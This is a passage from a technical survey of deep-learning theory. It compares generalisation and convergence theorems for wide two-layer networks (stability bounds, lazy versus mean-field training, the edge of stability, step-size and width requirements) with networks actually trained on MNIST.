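We can bound the difference by comparing two runs of gradient descent from the same start, one on $S$ and one on $S^{(i)}$. If the loss is convex and the step size small enough, the steps on the shared examples never move the two runs further apart. Only the replaced example can increase the distance between them, by at most $2\eta G/n$ per step if gradients have length at most $G$. With $\eta=0.1$, $G=1$ and $n=60{,}000$, the runs are at most about 0.0033 apart after 1,000 steps.

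A network's loss is not convex, so each step can also multiply the existing distance between the two runs by up to $1+\eta\beta$ for a $\beta$-smooth loss. With $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, that factor compounds to $1.1^{1{,}000}$ over 1,000 steps, which makes the bound useless. Hardt et al. (2016) avoided this by shrinking the step size in proportion to $1/t$, which can slow training badly.

Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, found a better way for two-layer networks with a smooth activation, fixed output signs and the logistic loss. They proved that the most negative curvature of the training loss $\hat F$ at weights $w$ is at worst

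$$-\frac{\beta_\sigma R^2}{\sqrt h}\,\hat F(w),$$

where $R$ bounds the length of the inputs and $\beta_\sigma$ the second derivative of the activation. A wide network therefore has a nearly convex loss, and it becomes more nearly convex as training lowers the loss. For 10,000 tanh units, inputs of length 1 and a loss of 0.01, the curvature is never below $-0.00008$. The gradient on an example is also at most proportional to the loss on it, so replacing an example that the network already fits well barely changes the weights.

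Their bound depends on $g(\varepsilon)$, the distance that the weights must move from the start to reach a training loss of $\varepsilon$. After $T$ steps, the average gap between test loss and training loss is at most

$$\frac{24\,\rho^2R^2\,g(1/T)^2}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the largest slope of the activation, provided that the width is at least a constant times $g(1/T)^4$. Under Ji and Telgarsky's separability condition, $g$ grows only logarithmically. The expected test loss is then of order $1/T+1/n$, up to logarithms, at a width of order $\ln^4 T$, so about $n$ steps are enough for a loss of order $1/n$. Sixteen times the data would cut such a bound by about 94%, compared with 75% for the $1/\sqrt n$ rate of Ji and Telgarsky. An earlier stability analysis by Richards and Rabbat needed a width of order $T^2$ and gave a gap of order $T/n$.

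The constants are much less favourable. Taheri and Thrampoulidis show that, for data that a linear classifier separates with margin $\gamma$, a tanh network initialised at zero has $g(\varepsilon)=2\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.5$, inputs of length 1 and $n=T=60{,}000$, the bound on the gap is 0.77, while a network that outputs zero for every input has a loss of 0.69. The required width is about nine billion units. The example is also special because all units with the same output sign start and remain identical, and the network ends up making the same predictions as a linear classifier.

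### ReLU networks of any depth

The curvature argument fails for ReLU, whose slope jumps. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) refines the Rademacher approach to prove the same $1/n$ rate for ReLU networks. For $\ell$ hidden layers and data separable with margin $\gamma$, the test loss is of order $\ell^6/(n\gamma^2)$, up to logarithms, at a width of order $\ell^{16}/\gamma^8$. With one hidden layer, the depth factors $\ell^6$ and $\ell^{16}$ are both 1, and Lei and others had already proved this rate. With five hidden layers, they are 15,625 and about $1.5\times10^{11}$.

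Their proof compares the weights $W_t$ after $t$ steps with a fixed reference $\bar W$ that has a small training loss. In a wide network near its random start, each step satisfies

$$\|W_{t+1}-\bar W\|^2\le\|W_t-\bar W\|^2-\eta\hat F(W_t)+3\eta\hat F(\bar W).$$

As long as the network's loss is more than three times the reference's, each step moves the network closer to the reference. Adding up the steps shows that the weights stay near the reference and that the average loss falls like $1/T$. The only remaining step in the proof is to measure the complexity of the networks in that neighbourhood.

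A rate of $1/n$ is possible because averages of small values fluctuate less. A measured error rate $p$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p/n}$, which is of order $1/n$ when $p$ is also of order $1/n$.

Li and colleagues also criticise the assumption in Arora and colleagues' theorem that the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_0$, is positive. This eigenvalue tends to zero as the training set grows, and the required width grows as a power of $1/\lambda_0$. A margin does not have to shrink in this way, as the example of two inputs one degree apart showed.

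### With weight decay

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, 2026) analyse gradient descent with weight decay, which adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the squared loss. Their networks add each layer's output to its input, so the analysis does not quite cover plain two-layer networks. The activations must be analytic, which excludes ReLU, and one layer must have more weights than there are target numbers.

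Under these conditions, gradient descent comes close to a perfect fit and stays there for some stretch of training. During that stretch, the training loss is at most of order $\eta^2$ and its gradient at most of order $\eta$. Gradient descent therefore reaches an approximate stationary point with a small training error in finite time, and the weights do not have to stay near their starting values. The result assumes that the set of perfect fits separates the starting weights from the region of very small weights, so that weight decay must move the weights past a perfect fit on their way towards zero. Wang and colleagues do not derive this geometric property of the loss from the network or the data.

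One bound on the error on new data is based on dividing the input space into $n$ cells, one around each training input. The bound is the sum of three terms. The first is the training error, weighted by how much of the data falls into each cell. The second measures how far each training label is from the true answers elsewhere in its cell, and the third measures how much the network's output varies within a cell.

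Training can reduce the third term. Weight decay shrinks the bound on it by a factor of at least $1-2\eta\lambda$ per step, down to a remainder that is small if the layers scale almost like powers of their weights and the gradient is small. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, a tenfold reduction could take about 115,000 steps. A network may therefore fit its training set early and generalise only much later, a pattern called grokking.

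The second term does not depend on the network. If each cell contains the points closest to its training input, this term is three times the squared error of the rule that copies the label of the nearest training example. The bound therefore cannot show that a network does better than this rule, so it is more useful for explaining delays than for predicting the error on MNIST.

### Learning first, overfitting later

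So far a lower training loss has mostly been good news for the test error. With noisy labels this changes at some point, and Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculated when. Their network is

$$f(x)=\frac1h\sum_{r=1}^h a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x),$$

with hidden weight vectors of length 1 and output weights that all start at the same value $a_0$. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label depends on a single direction in the input space, plus noise of standard deviation $\tau$. Both layers train by gradient flow on the squared loss.

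They replaced each example's error, viewed as a random function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function of the same mean and covariance. In the limit of large $n$ and $d$, training then follows a closed set of equations for a few averages, which they solved numerically and for large widths. The solutions agreed well with SGD runs on real two-layer networks. When $a_0$ does not grow with the width and $n/(hd)$ stays fixed, training goes through three stages:

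| Training time | Training error | Test error | Size of output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| order 1 | falls | falls with it | order 1 |
| between 1 and $h$ | falls slowly | roughly constant | between 1 and $\sqrt h$ |
| order $h$ and later | falls to zero | rises | order $\sqrt h$ |

In the first stage, the hidden units turn towards the direction that determines the label. In the last stage they turn away from it, and the test error rises to that of a method with fixed features. In one setting, with $\tau=0.3$ and $n/(hd)=0.3$, the lowest possible error (half the mean squared error) is 0.045, and the network approaches it in the first stage. According to the formulas, the error at the end of training is between 0.128 and 0.150, about three times the minimum.

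Overfitting starts late because a network needs large output weights to fit noise, and these weights grow slowly. By an older theorem of Bartlett, their average size must be at least of order $\tau\sqrt{n/d}$. For $h=10{,}000$ and the setting above, $n/d$ is 3,000, so the output weights must grow from about 1 to about 16, ignoring constants. After the first stage, they initially grow by only order $1/h$ per unit of time.

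If the output weights start at order $\sqrt h$ instead, training is lazy at first, and the network quickly learns the best linear approximation to the true rule. It then skips the stage in which most of the learning takes place. Its hidden units move mainly in directions unrelated to the label, so the training error falls but the test error does not.

The timetable comes from physics methods and a Gaussian approximation, but Montanari and Urbani proved part of it. They showed that, for bounded activations, the gap between test and training error at time $t$ is at most of order $(a_0+a_1t)^2/\sqrt h$, where $a_1$ does not depend on the width. This bound is small only while $t$ is well below $h^{1/4}$. For 10,000 units, $h^{1/4}$ is 10, whereas in the approximate theory overfitting starts at a time of order 10,000.

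An approximate stationary point can therefore be a better place to stop than a point of zero training loss. On the plateau in the middle stage, the loss hardly falls, so the gradient is small while the training error is still close to the noise level. A rule that stops at a small gradient could stop there, with the best test error of the run. A theorem that guarantees convergence to zero training loss describes the end of training, when the test error is at its worst. The plateau also gets longer with width, so at a fixed $n/(hd)$ the choice of stopping time matters less for larger networks.

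MNIST is a milder case because it has few wrong labels. The result about larger networks also does not apply directly to the width sweep of Neyshabur and colleagues, which kept $n$ fixed, so $n/(hd)$ fell as width increased.

### Do the bounds need special step and batch sizes?

In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter objected that the width-independent bounds then available for two-layer ReLU networks relied on a "carefully curated" small step size, a large batch, or both. They were criticising two theorems. Li and Liang's theorem needs a step size of about $n^{-1.2}$ and batches of at least about $\sqrt n$, which for 60,000 images means a step size of about 0.000002 and batches of at least about 245. The theorem by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang needs a step size inversely proportional to the width.

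When the step size has to change with $n$ or $h$, such a bound cannot describe the MNIST experiments, which add data or hidden units and keep everything else fixed. The second bound also falls only like $n^{-0.16}$, which is a 36% drop for sixteen times the data, while the measured error in the deeper networks fell by 70%.

They did not discuss the bound of Arora and colleagues, but it has the same weakness. In the table, the loss is the average over the training examples, so that the step sizes are comparable.

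| Result | Step size | Examples per step |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Liang | about $n^{-1.2}$ | at least about $\sqrt n$ |
| Arora and colleagues | at most order $\lambda_0/n$ | all |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | constant, set by the smoothness of the loss | all |
| Li and colleagues | constant, smaller for deeper networks | all |
| Wang and colleagues | constant, set by the smoothness of the loss | all |
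| Montanari and Urbani | infinitely small | all |

For 60,000 images, $\lambda_0/n$ is at most 0.000008. The restriction to such small steps seems to come from the proof. In the idealised matrix formula, any step size below 4 works for the average loss, since no eigenvalue of $H^\infty$ exceeds $n/2$. Arora and colleagues used a step in their experiments that was at least 200,000 times $\lambda_0/n$ for their sample size. The newer theorems confirm that small steps are not essential. For one hidden layer, a step size of 0.05 satisfies the condition of Li and colleagues, whatever the width or the amount of data.

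The objection about step sizes doesn't apply to the newer results, but the one about batches does. They all use every example at each step, whereas the norm-based bounds behaved worst with small batches. Nagarajan and Kolter pointed out that noisy updates from small batches tend to help real networks generalise but make the proofs harder. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang even included a regulariser in their three-layer version of SGD to remove what the noise had added to the weights. None of the newer bounds contains the batch size, so they can't predict that the test error on MNIST falls slightly as batches get smaller.

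The $1/n$ rate may also be too fast for MNIST. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer network whose test error fell like $n^{-0.35}$, and an upper bound cannot keep falling faster than the error it bounds. They used SGD, so the comparison is not exact. But if full-batch training behaves similarly and the trend continues, the separability condition cannot hold on MNIST with a margin that stays fixed as the training set grows.

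## Do the theorems describe the networks that are trained on MNIST?

The convergence theorems do not cover the networks that people train on MNIST. For all 60,000 images, the theorem of Du and colleagues needs more than $10^{29}$ hidden units and a step size below about $10^{-5}$, while experimenters use a few hundred to 100,000 units and step sizes around 0.01. Most of this gap comes from the proofs, since ordinary networks fit MNIST easily. But at ordinary step sizes the loss may stop falling steadily, and the difference in the scale of the starting weights affects how much the hidden units learn.

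### The required width

The theorem requires a width of order $n^6/\lambda_0^4$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting Gram matrix $H^\infty$. For $n=60{,}000$, $n^6$ is about $5\times10^{28}$. The average eigenvalue of $H^\infty$ is $\tfrac12$, so $\lambda_0$ is at most $\tfrac12$, and dividing by $\lambda_0^4$ increases the required width by a factor of at least 16.

Nearly identical images make $\lambda_0$, the smallest eigenvalue of $H^\infty$, much smaller than $\tfrac12$, because $\lambda_0$ is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the $2\times2$ block for any two inputs. If two inputs of length 1 are 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) apart, the off-diagonal entry of their block is $\cos(0.1)\,(\pi-0.1)/2\pi\approx0.482$, so the block's smallest eigenvalue is about 0.018. The off-diagonal entry is close to the diagonal entry of $\tfrac12$ because only 3% of random hidden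 units are on for one input and off for the other. A single such pair raises the required width to about $4\times10^{35}$. MNIST has 1.8 billion pairs of training images, and many of the images are plain strokes for the digit 1, so some pairs are likely to be very close.

Satpathi and Srikant (2021), in *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that the closest pair of inputs almost determines the eigenvalue $\lambda_0$. Up to constants, $\lambda_0$ lies between the smallest angle between two inputs and that angle divided by $\sqrt{\ln(2n)+1}$, and this divisor is 3.6 for MNIST. They also proved a stronger form of convergence, in which the total change in the weights during training ends close to the smallest change that fits the data in the linearised network. For inputs of length 1, this requires a width of order $n^{10}/\lambda_0^{10}$, which for MNIST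 is $6\times10^{47}$ before dividing by $\lambda_0^{10}$.

Close pairs hinder real training much less, because two nearly identical digits usually have the same label. In the example, an error that both images share shrinks over 50 times faster than an error on which they differ. $\lambda_0$ sets the slower rate, which matters if the labels are arbitrary. An exact copy of an image, with the same label, would make $\lambda_0$ zero and the theorem inapplicable, but a network could fit both copies as easily as one.

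The later theorems have much weaker requirements. The table omits constants, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which one small change to the weights can improve all the network's answers at once.

| Result | Loss and activation | Width | For MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | squared, ReLU | $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ | $7\times10^{29}$ if $\lambda_0=0.5$, $4\times10^{35}$ if $\lambda_0=0.018$ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | squared, ReLU | $n^4/d^3$ | $3\times10^{10}$ |
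| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | squared, smooth | $n^2/d$ | $5\times10^6$ |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | logistic, ReLU | $1/\gamma^8$ | $10^8$ if $\gamma=0.1$ |
| Nitanda and colleagues | logistic, smooth | $n^{3/4}$ | 3,800 |

Only the last requirement falls within the usual range of widths, and it omits how the width depends on the margin. The widths of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi apply to well-spread inputs, and handwritten digits are not well spread. The theorem of Li and colleagues would cover a network with 1,024 units if the margin were 0.42, and one with 100,000 units if it were 0.24. If two images with different labels were 0.1 radians apart, the margin would be at most 0.096 and the theorem would require at least about 140 million units.

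The proof by Du and colleagues requires a width of order $(n^2/\lambda_0^2)\ln(n/\delta)$ just to make the Gram matrix well conditioned at the random start, which is at least $2\times10^{11}$ for MNIST. Soudry and Carmon's condition for good local minima, $hd\ge n$, requires only 77 hidden units on MNIST. This is much closer to what experimenters need in practice, but the condition guarantees nothing about gradient descent.

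### The step size

For the average loss that experimenters use, the theorem's step size is of order $\lambda_0/n$. On MNIST this is at most $8\times10^{-6}$, and $3\times10^{-7}$ if two images are 0.1 radians apart. Neyshabur and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 on MNIST, which is at least 1,200 times larger, and added momentum. At the theorem's step size and guaranteed rate, cutting the squared error by a factor of $e$ would take about $3\times10^{10}$ passes through the data, while their runs lasted at most 1,000 passes.

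This restriction also comes from the proof, because the linearised network can be trained with any step size below 4. But when the weights move further, the curvature of the loss changes during training and can make the largest usable step size much smaller.

The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. On the loss $\tfrac12ax^2$, the sharpness is $a$, and a gradient step with step size $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta a$. If $a=20$, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of $-0.8$, so $x$ converges to zero. A step size of 0.11 gives a factor of $-1.2$, so $x$ moves further from zero at each step. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is therefore unstable once the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$.

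### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that full-batch gradient descent tends to drive networks up to this limit and keep them there. In one experiment they trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a step size of 0.01. The sharpness rose to $2/0.01=200$. The weights then oscillated more and more strongly along the most curved direction, and the loss spiked after about 215 further steps. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over long periods, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

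Reducing the step size from $2/200$ to $2/300$ during training made the sharpness immediately rise again until it reached the new limit. The step size therefore influences which solution gradient descent finds, as well as how fast it gets there.

A small enough step size avoids the edge of stability, but training can then be very slow. When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow for a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228. A stable step size would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it took 329 steps.

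The descent guarantee for a $\beta$-smooth loss fails at the edge. For any step size, the inequality behind it is

$$L(\theta_{t+1})\le L(\theta_t)-\eta\Big(1-\frac{\beta\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2 .$$

If the curvature bound $\beta$ equals $2/\eta$, the bracket is zero and the inequality no longer guarantees that the loss falls. If $\beta$ is larger, the inequality allows the loss to rise. The bound on the time to reach an approximate stationary point comes from summing the guaranteed decreases, so it gives no guarantee when $\beta \ge 2/\eta$.

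At the edge of stability, the gradient can be large even when the loss is small. Suppose the weights oscillate by 0.01 on either side of a valley floor whose curvature is 200. The loss is $\tfrac12\times200\times0.01^2=0.01$ above the floor, but the gradient norm is $200\times0.01=2$. A rule that stops training only when the gradient norm reaches 0.01 would continue long after the classifier had become good.

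Shrinking the step size to match the curvature restores the guarantee but slows training. When Cohen and colleagues set each step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness, the loss fell at every step. With a fixed step size of 1 divided by the initial sharpness, the loss often rose, but training was much faster. Mu and Klabjan's shrinking step sizes follow a different formula, but they also slow training to keep the loss falling steadily.

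Sharpness probably rises only mildly when wide two-layer networks are trained on MNIST. Cohen and colleagues found that it rises less in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks. In the infinitely wide lazy limit, the Hessian does not change during training. For the network of Du and colleagues, the sharpness of the average loss then stays below $\tfrac12$, far from the threshold of 200 for a step size of 0.01.

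A two-layer network can still reach the edge of stability, as a tanh network did on a one-dimensional regression task in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that two-layer networks can converge despite high sharpness, but that their sharpness often ends further below $2/\eta$ than that of deep networks.

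Theorists have begun to explain why training at the edge of stability does not diverge. Zhu and colleagues constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved, for a large region of starting points, that gradient descent ends with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites more recent work, including a 2026 paper on provable convergence at the edge. These results do not yet prove convergence for MNIST networks at ordinary step sizes.

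The MNIST sweeps also used small batches and momentum. With momentum 0.9, the stability limit for full-batch training rises from $2/\eta$ to $3.8/\eta$, or 380 at a step size of 0.01. With small batches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value. Smaller batches also tend to lead to less sharp regions, an effect that a theory of full-batch training cannot predict.

### Lazy training and the scale of the output

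A very wide network can stay close to its linear approximation because of the way theorists scale its output. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018, *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*) showed that almost any model can do this if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. They call training lazy when, throughout training, the weights follow nearly the same path as in the linearised model.

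The model $\alpha(uv-1)$ shows how this works. Its weights start at $u=v=1$, so its output starts at 0, and the target is 1. If $\alpha=1$, $uv$ has to double, so each weight grows by 41%. If $\alpha=100$, $uv$ only has to reach 1.01, so each weight grows by 0.5%. The derivatives of the output, $\alpha v$ and $\alpha u$, change by the same percentages. At $\alpha=100$ they are almost constant, so the model is practically linear in its weights throughout training.

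For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues measure this effect by

$$q=\|f(\theta_0)-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2f(\theta_0)\|}{\|Df(\theta_0)\|^2},$$

where $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Training is lazy if $q$ is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ multiplies both derivatives by $\alpha$, so $q$ falls like $1/\alpha$ as long as the starting error stays bounded.

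Now take a two-layer network whose output is $s$ times the sum of its units' contributions. For smooth units with random starting contributions that average zero, $q$ is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt h}+\frac{1}{hs}.$$

Du and colleagues use $s=1/\sqrt h$, which makes both terms $1/\sqrt h$. Their value falls from 0.03 at 1,024 units to 0.006 at 32,768, so the network becomes lazier as it widens. With the mean-field scaling, $s=1/h$, the second term is 1 at every width, and the network need not become lazy.

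### The mean-field limit

Under the mean-field scaling, the output is an average over the hidden units, and each unit has to move a substantial distance to change it. As the width goes to infinity, the individual units merge into a density $\rho_t$ over the possible weights of a unit. Up to a change of time scale, gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla\Psi(\cdot\,;\rho_t)\big),$$

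where $\Psi(w;\rho)$ is the rate at which the loss changes if we add a little more density at the weights $w$. Each unit moves downhill on $\Psi$, and $\Psi$ changes as the other units move. The hidden features therefore adapt to the data even at infinite width, whereas the Gram matrix of a lazy network stays fixed.

Convergence is harder to prove in the mean-field regime, where most global convergence theorems are asymptotic and give no rate. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, connected this regime to the lazy one by scaling the output by $\alpha/h$, where $\alpha=\sqrt h$ is the lazy scaling and $\alpha=1$ the mean-field one. For large $\alpha$, they proved that the training loss falls at a geometric rate down to a certain accuracy, even with weight decay and added noise. The noise can push individual weights far from their initial values,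 so the proof shows instead that the distribution of the weights stays close to its initial distribution. They also object that the lazy theory requires weights to stay much closer to their initial values than the weights do in experiments.

Extra width may speed up training less outside the lazy regime. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) trained a network with quadratic units to match the output of a smaller one, using each random input only once. The loss stays on a plateau until some unit begins to align with the smaller network. While the alignments are small, the units evolve independently, so extra units mainly raise the chance that one starts with favourable weights. Extra width therefore shortens the plateau only modestly.

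Many weight settings fit the smaller network exactly, and training ends at the one closest to the random start. Training can therefore tend towards nearby solutions even when the hidden units learn features.

### Where practical starting weights fall

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, classified starting scales by the relative distance that the hidden weights move:

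$$\frac{\|U-U^0\|_F}{\|U^0\|_F}.$$

As the width grows, this ratio goes to zero in the linear (lazy) regime and to infinity in the condensed regime. In the critical regime between them, which includes the mean-field scaling, it stays of order 1. They illustrated this with 1,000 hidden units and four points on a line. With the lazy scaling, the fitted curve was jagged and the units hardly changed direction. With the mean-field scaling, the curve was smooth. With much smaller weights, the active units gathered in a few directions and the fitted curve had straight segments.

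The common starting schemes do not all fall in the same regime. He initialisation gives the hidden weights variance $2/d$ and the output weights variance $2/h$, which leads to lazy training as the width grows. Xavier initialisation gives the hidden weights variance $2/(h+d)$ instead, and Luo and colleagues place it at the same point as the mean-field scaling. We can see the difference by multiplying the typical size of a unit's output weight by the typical length of its incoming weights and summing over all units. For $d=784$ and one output, the totals are:

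| Width $h$ | He initialisation | Xavier initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 | 42 |
| 32,768 | 362 | 55 |
| Infinite | infinite | 56 |

At 1,024 units, the two schemes are similar because $h$ is not yet much larger than $d$. At 32,768 units, they differ by a factor of almost seven. A width sweep can therefore change the regime as well as the number of units, depending on the initialisation. The total of 56 is also large compared with a target of 1, so even a very wide Xavier network may need only small relative changes in its weights to fit a few examples.

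The most direct measurement for two-layer networks is how far the hidden units turned in the width sweeps of Neyshabur and colleagues. By that measure, the small networks were far from lazy training and the largest were much closer to it.

*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that a split into lazy and rich regimes is too coarse to describe how networks learn features. It measures how well the hidden layers separate points from different classes. Two networks whose weights move equally far can still differ in how useful their new features are.

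### Does lazy training do worse on MNIST?

On MNIST, lazy training seems to do slightly better than feature learning for fully connected networks. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 10,000 images, with the ten digits split at random into two groups. They multiplied the output by a factor $\alpha$ and measured how much the kernel, the function whose values fill the Gram matrix, changed during training. For networks that already have the $1/\sqrt h$ scaling, the transition between lazy training and feature learning occurs where $\alpha\sqrt h$ is of order 1 and the kernel changes by about as much as its own size.

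When $\alpha\sqrt h$ was large, the test error approached that of a model whose kernel stays fixed at its starting value, and this regime gave the lower test error on MNIST. The networks had three hidden layers and smooth activations, so the result is only indirect evidence about two-layer ReLU networks. The result also depends on the form of the input. When Geiger and colleagues reduced each image to its first ten principal components (the ten directions in which the images vary most), feature learning did as well as the fixed-kernel regime or slightly better.

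Their experiments also suggest why width helps. The trained function varies from one random start to another, and the variance falls like $1/h$ in both regimes. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks trained from different starts removed most of this variation, and on Fashion-MNIST the averaged networks had nearly the same test error at every width. Much of the gain from width may therefore come from less randomness in the trained network rather than from better features.

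Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, suggest a reason why lazy training does better than feature learning on images. Feature learning tends to leave only a few active directions among the hidden units, at most about one per training example, and the resulting function bends more sharply than the lazy one. A small deformation of an image rarely changes its class, so a function that varies smoothly under deformations should classify better. They found that the outputs of lazy networks do vary less under deformations.

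They also derived error rates for two-layer ReLU networks on random target functions on a sphere. If the target is smooth enough, the squared error falls like

$$n^{-2-2/(d-1)}\ \text{(lazy)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n^{-1-3/(d-1)}\ \text{(feature learning)}.$$

For $d=784$ these rates are close to $n^{-2}$ and $n^{-1}$, but they differ only if the target has, roughly speaking, more than about 390 derivatives. The argument about deformations is therefore more relevant to MNIST than these rates.

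The reverse holds when the labels depend on a few directions in the input. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks to imitate a network with three hidden units on 100-dimensional inputs. With the lazy scaling, the test error was high and rose with width, while with the mean-field scaling it stayed close to zero.

Convolutional networks also benefit from learning features. Chizat and colleagues found that a widened convolutional network classified 89.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with ordinary training and 61.7% when linearised. But the linearised network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, so part of its failure was due to slow optimisation. In later work on MNIST, Geiger and colleagues reported that the error of a convolutional network fell like $n^{-1/2}$ with feature learning and $n^{-1/3}$ with lazy training. At these rates, sixteen times the data would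 cut the error by 75% with feature learning and 60% with lazy training.

Not all the evidence on very wide two-layer networks favours lazy training. The study of 4,000 to 8,000 hidden units on a subset of MNIST found large test errors, which it attributed to noisy features. The studies differ in their losses, initialisation scales and stopping rules. For fully connected networks on MNIST, lazy theory may therefore predict the test error fairly well without accurately describing how the weights move.

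### The smaller assumptions

Fixing the output layer is mainly a convenience. Du and colleagues trained both layers under gradient flow and needed little extra width. Fixing it matters more when the initial weights are small, because training may then depend on the output weights being able to change sign, as in the three-point example of Boursier and Flammarion.

The assumption that inputs have length 1 is also made for convenience. Du and colleagues note that their proof still works if all lengths lie between two positive limits, though the required width then depends on the ratio of the limits. Chen, Cao and colleagues assume only that the lengths are at most 1. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the brightness of an image doubles every score, so the predicted digit stays the same. However, rescaling the images changes how strongly each one influences training.

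The squared loss is a more serious restriction. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem for the logistic loss needs far less width, but it requires separable data and covers only a limited training time. The time limit is needed because the weights keep growing under the logistic loss, so a network of fixed width eventually moves too far for its linear approximation to hold. With the squared loss, the network can fit the data perfectly close to its initial weights and stop there.

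Theorists have also analysed SGD, but Nagarajan and Kolter objected in 2019 that the width-independent error bounds then available relied on small steps, large batches or both. These conditions suppress the noise from small batches, which affects both the sharpness and the distance the weights travel. Replacing SGD with full-batch gradient descent therefore changes the solution that training finds, even if both methods fit every training image.
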